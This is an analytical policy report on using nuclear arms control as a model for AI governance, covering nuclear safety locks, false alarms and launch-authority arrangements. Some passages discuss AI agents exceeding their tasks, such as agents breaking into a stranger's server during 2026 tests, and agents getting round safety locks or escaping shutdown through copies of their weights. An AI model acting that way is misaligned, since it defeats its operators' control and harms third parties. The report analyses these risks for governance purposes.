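# Nuclear arms control as a model for AI, and the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used

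## What the nuclear analogy says, and what it assumes about who acts

The nuclear analogy is the argument that something true of nuclear weapons or their control will also be true of artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats, company chiefs and scholars all make it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the world's civilian nuclear sites. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts both proposals and a letter in which leading AI scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

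Nuclear technology and AI could both kill on an enormous scale, both have peaceful uses, and great powers compete over both. But governments built nuclear arms control arrangements around a weapon that stays in its silo until someone orders its launch, while an AI system that can act may do damage nobody ordered. How much that difference matters depends on what each arrangement needed to work.

### Nuclear control in brief

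A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium whose atoms split readily and release neutrons that split more atoms. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235. A government that wants a bomb must therefore enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either route takes a large industrial plant, and for most countries getting the material has been harder than designing the bomb.

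The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that it stays peaceful. Its safeguards use declarations, measurements and inspections to detect nuclear material taken for weapons. Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use, normally by the state that holds it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, those members gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The NPT is the main treaty for nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a weapon from spreading to more states or groups. Arms control means agreements between states that limit weapons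 or their numbers, testing or use.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a consequence that the actor would not accept. During the Cold War it came to depend on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Deterrence can work without inspectors or a treaty, but it needs leaders who want to survive and who believe the threat.

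### The use assumption

Each of these arrangements works by influencing people who make decisions. Inspections are meant to catch a government that has chosen to cheat, and deterrent threats are aimed at a leader who is considering an attack. The arrangements rely on what this report calls the use assumption, that a dangerous technology does great harm only when human leaders, acting for a state, decide to use it. This belief is so natural in the nuclear case that people rarely state it.

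The assumption that states decide when a weapon is used can fail in at least two ways. A terrorist who sets off a stolen bomb decides to use it, but not on behalf of a state. An AI system that starts doing harm by itself breaks the assumption more fundamentally, because there is no decision to use it that anyone could have deterred or forbidden.

Even for nuclear weapons, the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used holds only because engineers and officers worked hard to make it hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. For nuclear technology as a whole the assumption is false, since the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout across Europe without anyone deciding that it should.

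The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularised the contrast between weapons, which people decide how to use, and AI, which can make decisions itself. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a festival audience in London that atom bombs could not make decisions and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He makes the argument most fully in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*. There he says that whoever invents a printing press decides what to print, and whoever invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, but an AI starts to make such choices itself, eventually including which new AIs to develop. In October 2026, on stage in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, he called this the most important thing to understand about AI, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

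Some of his examples are stronger than others. In an El País interview, he says that nuclear energy does not decide whether to destroy a city, but an AI-guided drone could decide which of two buildings to crash into (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). Yet the person who launches an armed drone and lets it pick a target has already decided to attack. Land mines, which armies have used for a very long time, also explode without an order at that moment. The use assumption holds less strictly in these cases, but it still holds, because a person chose to use a weapon and left some of the details to a mechanism. It fails when the system begins something harmful that no human set out to do.

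An essayist for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, comes closer to that case. The essayist argues that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety requires controlling people and also a system that might outwit its makers or change for the worse when an adversary tampers with it. People in the Cold War feared that a doomsday device would go off by mistake, but the device they imagined was crude and had no aims. The essayist sees no nuclear equivalent of the alignment problem, the problem of keeping an AI system's values and actions compatible with what its owner wants.

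The same essayist nonetheless advises strategists to return to Cold War deterrence theory to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The essayist argues that strategic studies has no other body of thought as rich on mutual vulnerability and managing escalation. That may well be true, but the theory is about rival governments, and it doesn't help with a machine that neither government controls.

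### Tool or agent

Harari told *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not just a tool. In a direct reply, *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, calls this statement erroneous. She describes three ways of talking about AI. The first, where she places Harari, treats AI as a competitor that will displace people. The second treats it as a collaborator, which she thinks wrongly puts people and artefacts on the same level. She defends the third, which treats AI as an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes.

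Her case depends on a demanding definition of an agent as something that acts with forethought and intentionality and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. She writes that machines cannot currently do these things. She also has a political worry that talk of machine agency takes agency away from people and only seems to give it to machines. She cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who argues that it actually passes to whoever designs and controls the machines.

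Much of the dispute is over the word "agent". Engineers use it in a more modest sense than Margaryan does, for an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions without approval of each one. Such a system can upset the use assumption without having an inner life. Suppose a company tells one to complete a security exercise, and the system breaks into a stranger's server on the way, as AI agents did in several tests in 2026. Even if the company was using a tool, as Margaryan would say, nobody at the company chose the break-in. If the operators also cannot promptly stop or correct a system that is acting against their wishes, they have lost control of it, whether or not it has intentions.

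Margaryan has a stronger argument about responsibility. People chose to train the system, connect it to the internet and start the task, and a law or treaty can apply to all of those choices, even if a firm whose product has done damage finds it convenient to say that the AI decided.

The two sides differ less than they appear to about what governments should do, and the useful question between them is when the last human decision is made. With a bomb, that decision is the launch, made right before the harm by someone who knows what will follow. With an AI agent, it may be the decision to start an ordinary job, made hours or days before the harm by someone who didn't expect any. An arrangement that governs decisions to build and run a technology could handle the AI case, but one that waits for a decision to attack could not.

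### What scholars have borrowed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a systematic review by a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the best place to look for how much of the scholarly literature takes account of this. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then followed up reference lists. She kept the 43 works whose main subject was AI risk or governance and which drew openly on the nuclear domain to give advice about it.

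She sorts them by the problem they address:

| Problem area | What the works look at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and governance | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed plans for international control | Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security |
| International security and strategy | Races, deterrence and stability between rival powers | Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it |
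| International institutions and agreements | Inspection, verification and treaties | An "IAEA for AI" |
| Domestic safety regulation | Licensing, audits, liability and incident reports | Rules that make developers show that risks stay below a set threshold |

Unlike the other groups, the domestic group borrows mostly from nuclear power stations, so it doesn't need the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used. A reactor can do terrible harm even when everyone involved wants it to run safely. Regulators therefore require the operator to show in advance that the plant is safe, and several of the works Hatz reviews would require the same of AI developers. She finds this group quite optimistic. But the essayist's point about control implies a limit to the comparison. An AI system pursuing a goal may find a way around a safety measure because the measure is in its way, a problem reactor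 engineers haven't had to plan for because reactors don't pursue goals.

Hatz also gathers the differences that authors themselves concede between the two domains:

- AI is software, and nuclear material is a physical substance.
- AI progresses at a speed without precedent.
- Private industry leads in AI, whereas states took early control of nuclear work.
- Monitoring and verification are much harder for AI.
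- No consensus about AI's risks exists to match the one that followed Hiroshima.

Elsewhere she adds that AI is a general-purpose technology and that its course is hard to predict. All of these points are true. In 2023, for example, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's figures. But every item on her list is about who holds the technology, how quickly it develops or how well outsiders can see it, and none is about what the technology may do by itself.

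Other papers also fail to identify AI's capacity to act without a human decision as a difference from nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero list ten features that only AI has, including falling cost and open availability, but the closest they come is that AI "can resemble human intelligence". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) includes autonomous agents acting without alignment among the irreversible dangers that make AI like nuclear technology, then names the speed of AI's spread as the key difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) builds on nuclear arms control partly because the stakes are comparable and partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. It grants that no historical analogy captures AI fully, and prefers clarity to precision. But intuitions about deterrence concern leaders who decide whether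 to use weapons, so relying on them makes the comparison easy to follow while also bringing in the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used.

Hatz's list compresses 43 works into a few lines, so an item missing from it may well be present in the works themselves. Ord, for example, worries about how little time rivals would leave for research on safety and control. Hatz's selection rules also excluded papers that argue for stretching existing law to cover particular applications, such as AI-enabled weapons or military decision support, and one would expect those papers to dwell on machines that choose targets. The list is good evidence of which differences this literature treats as standard objections, but weaker evidence of what its writers have thought about.

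Hatz argues that most uses of the nuclear analogy do not depend on close similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, in reply to critics who say the two are too different to compare. Nuclear history gives scholars concepts for describing strategic rivalry, including the ways the two cases differ. It also offers warnings. The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control, for example, suggests that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Finally, it makes radical ideas respectable, since serious people once proposed handing nuclear technology to an international body.

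This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it supports some uses of that history better than others. The point about radical ideas holds whatever AI turns out to be like. Warnings drawn from the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, however, depend on noticing those differences, and a reader who has not noticed that AI can act will miss the warning that follows. The borrowed language also needs care, because "deterrence" and "diversion" imply a decision-maker, and someone who describes an AI problem in those words has already partly assumed who acts.

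### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Some proposals go beyond language and warnings and rest on the inference that an arrangement will work for AI because it worked for nuclear weapons. This inference needs more support than a general resemblance. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, gives a clear account of what it needs.

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton starts with the form of analogical argument found in old logic books. One thing has a certain property, and a second thing resembles the first in some respect, so the second has the property too. The form is useless as a test because bad arguments fit it as easily as good ones. Whales resemble fish but don't have gills, and the lines on Mars that looked like canals weren't canals. Philosophers have tried to repair the form by adding conditions, such as how to weigh likenesses against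 differences, but Norton thinks the repairs will never end. In his view, no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. An analogy is always justified by a particular fact that covers both things, and we judge the argument by finding out whether that fact is true.

Norton's best example is Galileo, who in 1610 described points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of daylight. The points grew and then merged with the lit part. On Earth, mountain peaks catch the sun before the plains do, and Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains. Norton shows that this conclusion depends very little on the resemblance to Earth. It depends on the fact that the moving dark patches are shadows, cast by sunlight travelling in straight lines. Given that fact, the bright points must be high ground, and geometry gives their height, up to about four miles. Galileo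 could equally have used a face turning towards a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up first. The Moon's large depressions also resembled seas on Earth, but that resemblance supported no conclusion, because there was no comparable fact about water to justify one.

An analogy can also hold in some cases and fail in others. Engineers use the Reynolds analogy to relate the friction that slows a fluid in a pipe to the heat that the fluid gives up to the pipe's walls. Its exact form is f/8 = St, where f is a number measuring friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Friction is easier to measure than heat transfer, so the equation is useful where it holds. Measurements show that it is roughly true for gases in turbulent flow and false for liquids and for smooth flow.

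Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia who has a rival theory, argues in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020) that Norton asks too much. Scientists often do not have the connecting fact when they begin, Bartha objects. They use an analogy to pick out a conjecture worth exploring, and find the fact only at the end of the work, if at all. Norton (2020), in *Author's Responses*, agrees that discovery may well go that way. But his subject is justification, and he maintains that an inference without the connecting fact is a fallacy, however useful it was as a hint.

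Hatz and Norton can both be right about AI policy, at different stages of it. A researcher looking for ideas may take hints from anywhere, which is close to Hatz's view. Norton's view applies when a government is about to stake its security on a treaty, because the treaty should rest on something true of AI. Bartha's theory leads to much the same test. He asks whether the two cases differ in anything that helped produce the result in the original. If they do, the result may not carry over.

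For each argument borrowed from nuclear arms control, we can ask which fact made the nuclear arrangement work and whether that fact holds for AI that can act on its own. Sometimes the fact has nothing to do with who decides to use the weapon, so AI's capacity to act doesn't weaken the argument. If the fact is that states decide when a weapon is used, or depends on that assumption, the argument fails for AI systems that act without orders, though it may still hold for AI that does only what governments tell it to do.

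### A small example: from uranium to chips

Governments limited the spread of the bomb largely by controlling fissile material. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips, so AI needs chips as a bomb needs uranium. By this analogy, governments can limit dangerous AI by controlling chips.

Control of nuclear material worked because nobody can build a bomb without a scarce physical input that outsiders can find and count. Klyman and Piliero, who are generally sceptical of the nuclear analogy, accept this part of it. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of advanced chips, few organisations have them, and the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Chips are harder to count because they give off no radiation, as Hatz reports from Sastry and colleagues' work on governing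 compute. Still, they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, so there is a factual basis for controlling them to limit who can build the largest models.

The analogy weakens once the model exists. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but a trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without repeating the training. Running a copy also takes chips, but far fewer than training. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear control benefits from a clear line between peaceful and military work. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so an inspector who finds either has grounds for suspicion. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent on the same chips.

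AI's capacity to act creates another problem. Uranium accounting gives warning because missing material suggests that a government has decided to divert it. But even if every chip were registered and held by a licensed firm, a model lawfully trained on those chips could start doing harm that nobody ordered, and the chip accounts would show nothing missing.

An AI system still needs chips to run when no human is giving it orders. If it acts against its operators' wishes, whoever controls the machines it runs on may be able to switch it off, provided that no copy of its weights is running elsewhere. Uranium control never had to include a way to switch off a weapon, because no one needs to switch off a bomb in storage.

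## How nuclear weapons were made to wait for a human order

If the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used has weak points, they should appear first in nuclear weapons, which inspired it. Engineers and officers spent decades making sure that a stored bomb would do nothing until somebody ordered it to, so it needs no off switch. But in 1961 two American hydrogen bombs went through several of the steps towards exploding because the plane carrying them broke up. In the same period, American generals had advance permission to fire nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president.

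The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists seven nuclear-armed states that have pledged in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They would hardly need to promise this if the weapons could not be used without a human decision.

### Always and never

Under what American weapons specialists call the always/never rule, a nuclear weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never explode when it is not, as the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* puts it. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this a dilemma, because measures that help with one half tend to harm the other. According to an essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks, governments want political control and no accidents, but they also believe that a threat to retaliate deters only if retaliation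 is certain, even after a surprise attack. A lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one whose commanders have just died. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thought that politicians had asked the American commands to do the impossible.

A nuclear weapon might go off in four ways. In deliberate use, a leader with the authority to order an attack does so, knowing roughly what is going on. In accidental use, nobody orders an attack, and a fire, crash or electrical fault sets off the weapon. In unauthorised use, someone without the authority, such as a rogue officer or a thief, decides to fire. In mistaken use, a leader with the authority orders an attack because of false information, such as a warning of missiles that don't exist.

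Accidental and unauthorised use break the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used. Mistaken use satisfies the assumption, because a state's leader does decide. But a threat of retaliation cannot prevent mistaken use, since the leader already believes that the other side has attacked.

### Preventing accidents

Accidents were the easiest of these to prevent at first. In early American weapons, crews kept the fissile material apart from the explosives until they armed the bomb, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the armed forces adopted sealed-pit weapons, which hold the fissile core permanently inside. The change saved time for the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and wanted part of its fleet always ready. But bombers now carried everything needed for a nuclear explosion in one casing.

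The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) collects documents from this period. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation approached zero. A year later Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the engineering of American bombs, produced a more guarded study, apparently by a young physicist named Carl Carlson. He thought absolute safety was impossible as long as the weapons also had to be ready, and wrote that safety was a matter of "playing percentages". He also worried that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

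The idea of one-point safety was gaining ground at that time. Chemical explosives surround a bomb's core and must squeeze it in a precise way to produce the full nuclear explosion. A bullet or a fire would probably set them off at a single point, so designers try to make weapons in which such a detonation releases almost no nuclear energy. The present American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that it releases nuclear energy equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT.

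Two other limits apply before a weapon receives its arming signals. In normal handling, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million.

To meet these limits, engineers put the parts that trigger the explosion behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, including lightning. The proper signals can enter only through two independent gates, called stronglinks. One opens when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which shows that a person intends to use the weapon. The other opens when sensors detect the expected flight path, which for a ballistic missile means leaving the atmosphere and coming back. Another part, called a weaklink, fails early under heat or shock, so that a fire disables the weapon before damaging the gates.

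The Department of Defense also requires that a human enter the intent signal, which the weapon cannot store. This requirement builds into the hardware the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used.

### Preventing unauthorised use

Stronglinks protect a weapon against lightning and fire, but protecting it from people, who can try to guess the pattern, takes something else. American weapons scientists have often told a story about inspectors who visited a German airfield in about 1960, where a plane carrying American nuclear weapons stood ready for take-off. A German pilot sat in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to leave without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, one of the visitors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

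A permissive action link (PAL) is a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters a code. The people guarding the weapon don't know the code. If the president orders its use, higher command sends the code to the crew, who enter it. On some early locks, two people each knew half. Too many wrong codes make the device block further attempts, and in later models an attempt to bypass it makes the weapon unusable until the factory has rebuilt it. Even with the PAL unlocked, the weapon still needs the human intent signal and the right flight path to detonate.

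The locks improved over time. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, lists types ranging from a mechanical combination lock, through four-digit and six-digit switches, to a twelve-digit switch that accepts several codes. Designers soon realised that a thief was more likely to wire around a lock than guess its code, so they buried later versions deep inside the weapon.

The armed forces long resisted the coded locks known as PALs, because a lock might stop a weapon from working when its use was ordered. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons deployed abroad still had no PALs. Fitting the rest took another two years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had for years kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros, a claim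 the Air Force denied.

Procedures fill gaps left by the locks. At least two cleared people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Defense screens these people for loyalty, judgement and medical fitness, and keeps checking them. Missile, submarine and bomber crews need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. These safeguards are strongest before a war begins. A second essay in War on the Rocks points out that the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any, and argues that the danger grows after a first limited strike.

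### Where the human decision was weak

#### Goldsboro

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two multi-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs on board. Both were set to "safe". On one of them, the break-up pulled out pins that a crew member would normally remove, and the bomb began its fuzing sequence, an important step toward detonation. It landed nearly intact, and an arming switch still on "safe" stopped it from detonating.

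The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator on its arming switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts the switch needed to work. The bomb was not close to detonating. Still, the impact had moved the same kind of switch that had just kept the first bomb from detonating, and switches of this kind had failed in other incidents.

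Engineers have described the episode as both encouraging and alarming, and both descriptions are fair. The switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended, but they had meant several barriers to hold, and nearly all of them gave way at once. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe, as Connecticut Public (2013) reported when the document became public. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time of the crash, said "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

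The crash matters for the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used because the crew never chose to arm anything, but the forces of the crash carried out steps that designers had reserved for the crew. After this and other accidents, American officials wrote stricter standards, and engineers developed better explosives and electrical barriers. Even so, when Sandia reviewed the stockpile in the mid-1970s, its experts could not work out how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident, and they listed four types that needed urgent attention. R. N. Brodie, who wrote Sandia's history of the subject in 1987, concluded that as long as assembled weapons exist, the probability of an unintended detonation is above zero.

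#### Authority given in advance

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published papers that complicate the usual public account, in which only the president can order a nuclear attack. In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that gave top commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. According to a later National Security Archive publication, those commanders, including the head of the Strategic Air Command, could respond if, for instance, Soviet missiles were on their way to the United States and nobody could reach the president. Later presidents kept similar arrangements until at least the 1970s. Whether any exist now is secret.

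Eisenhower was trying to solve the "always" problem, since an enemy who killed the president might otherwise escape retaliation. But Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower commanders early in a crisis.

*Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes the practice as authorising military action in advance, without knowing exactly when and how it will happen. That also fairly describes giving an AI agent a task and letting it run. In the nuclear case, though, the person who would act later was a general who had been told what to look for and could still refuse.

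#### Launch on warning, and Petrov

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. According to a Hudson Institute paper, both countries maintain forces that they can launch before an incoming attack destroys them on the ground. Launching them based on sensor data is called launch on warning. A human still makes the decision, but has only minutes and must rely almost entirely on that data. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system.

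A better-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. The computers reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had not been sure, but that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

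The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, since he had no power to launch anything and officers above him could have waited for radar confirmation, which would never have come. But his report reached them first, and he made it against the evidence of his instruments. He could do so because he knew what a real attack would look like, which the computers had no way to take into account.

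### Perimeter and North Korea

The Soviet Union went further than Eisenhower had. Blair (1993) wrote that on 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. He identified it as an exercise of Perimeter, a secret system often called the Dead Hand, which would order a massive counter-attack after an enemy had wiped out the Soviet leadership. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the system entered service in 1985.

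The fullest public description of how the Soviet Perimeter system works comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who talked to *Wired* in 2009 and whose account Gizmodo has retold. A senior official first has to switch the system on, normally during a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detects them, it checks whether its communication links to the General Staff still work. If they do, commanders are presumed alive and keep the decision. If they don't, the system gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. They can send up command missiles, which fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. The silos then open even if their crews are dead.

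If Yarynich was right, a leader turns Perimeter on and the officers in the bunker order the launch. Blair's 1993 article described the launch as automatic once the top commanders were dead, which doesn't fully match Yarynich's account. Former Soviet officials have said that planners considered and rejected a version with no people in the bunker. Almost everything known about Perimeter comes from a few insiders, and nobody outside Russia can check whether it still works as Yarynich described. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty.

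This makes Perimeter a weaker precedent for handing the launch decision to a machine than some writers on AI suppose. It is a better precedent for moving that decision to people who have little left to decide. Three officers who have lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments show nuclear explosions might well refuse to fire, but the designers had left them few reasons to. Yarynich defended the system by arguing that it made mistaken use less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real.

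North Korea has been blunter. Under a law its parliament adopted in September 2022, if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The law does not define "automatically", which could refer to a machine but could as easily mean standing orders to commanders, as in Eisenhower's case. North Korea has a motive for leaving this vague, since it wants its enemies to believe that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent a nuclear strike.

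### What governments now promise

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was notable between two rivals, but the statement is a single clause with no means of checking compliance. The Arms Control Association's factsheet lists the other pledges, which vary considerably in wording.

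| State | Recent wording, in brief |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use (May 2026) |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, with the United States) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the highest leadership (2026) |
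| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons systems are under human control (November 2025) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The American and Russian entries come from national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France repeated its 2022 commitment in its own report. The list omits North Korea and Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

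The American, British and French wording covers "informing" the decision as well as making it, so it should limit what AI may do in warning and advice. The Biden–Xi sentence covers only the decision, so a government could keep that promise even if AI wrote everything its leader read before deciding.

The states don't agree on the vocabulary either. In its comments on a UN General Assembly resolution about military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. Pakistan used that phrase in its own comments. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds little clarity about what states mean by any of these terms. According to the Arms Control Association, the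 major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

Negotiators have had even more trouble with conventional weapons that choose their own targets. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up possible rules on such weapons by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while activists told the Associated Press it was watered down, according to ABC News' *Nations at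 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The United States and Russia thus endorse human control of nuclear weapons but resist a treaty that would require it of drones. One likely reason is that launching nuclear weapons without a leader's decision has little military benefit unless the leader is dead, whereas a drone that has lost its radio link is useless unless it can continue on its own. If so, the nuclear pledges were easy to make because they gave up little military advantage, and they are poor evidence that governments will keep humans in charge when doing so means losing a battle.

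### Would any leader hand over the launch?

Many people doubt that any leader would ever give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. They argue that no one gives away the greatest power they have, and that an error could destroy the leader's own country. American officers told TWZ, in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide on nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch.

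The record partly supports this. As far as anyone knows, neither Eisenhower nor the designers of Perimeter removed humans entirely from the decision to launch. But both handed over part of the leader's decision because they feared that an enemy would kill the leader first. A government that came to fear a faster or more precise attack would have the same motive. It might also reason, as Yarynich did, that automatic retaliation would make a rash launch less likely.

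A leader can also keep the decision but lose control over the information behind it. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in nuclear and cyber policy, asks what "in the loop" would mean if a president's only source of information were screens driven by a GPT model. That president would still meet the Pentagon's 2012 definition of the phrase, which was written for weapons in general and requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. Lin thinks the American promise, even though it covers "informing" the decision, does not ensure the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Pentagon policy requires for autonomous weapons.

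People do trust machines too readily, though accounts of the standard military example differ. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanley Center attributes this to the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system, which misidentified the airliner as a fighter. The US Navy's own investigation put more of the blame on the crew, who under stress reported that the plane was descending when their equipment showed it climbing. On either account, a human in the loop decided to fire based on a screen, with a few minutes to think.

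Lin accepts some uses of AI in nuclear forces. He thinks it is a good way to predict when equipment will need repair, for instance, because mistakes there do little harm and people have time to check. He suggests several tests for such uses, including whether the stakes are low, whether a human has time to review the output and whether anyone can compare it with the truth. The decision to use nuclear weapons fails all of these. He also doubts that AI would have caught the error in 1979, because recognising a test tape takes knowledge from outside the warning system. Petrov's knowledge of what a real attack would look like also came from outside the system.

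Lin is also concerned about weapons outside nuclear command. The navy has used an Aegis ship to shoot down a satellite, and the maker of the Aegis system is now adding AI to it. China might mistake an AI-driven launch from such a ship for an attack on its warning satellites. No government has promised to keep a human in the loop for attacks on satellites.

### What the locks imply for AI

States decide when a nuclear weapon is used mostly because people worked to make that true, though physics made the work easier. Fissile material has to come together in a precise way to cause a nuclear explosion, so engineers could identify the few events that lead to one and put a barrier in front of each. This took decades, often against the wishes of the armed forces, and the barriers nearly failed in the 1961 Goldsboro accident. Even the finished system relied on people such as the Soviet officer Stanislav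 Petrov to doubt their instruments.

The idea behind the intent signal applies quite well to AI. Designers can keep the permission for a dangerous step outside the machine, so that an AI agent cannot, for example, move money or enter another computer network without a credential that only a person holds. A rule in the agent's instructions is a much weaker barrier, because it works only if the agent follows it.

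An AI agent, unlike a bomb, may look for a way around its lock, so the lock has to withstand the agent itself. There is also no single event to block, because an agent can cause harm through a long series of steps that are each harmless in other circumstances, whereas a nuclear weapon can do its greatest damage only by exploding.

The "never" half of the rule, which forbids use without authorization, reduces the usefulness of AI agents more than that of nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon deters while it sits in its silo, so its owner loses almost nothing by making it wait for a code. Companies buy AI agents because they act without waiting, so each required approval makes them less useful.

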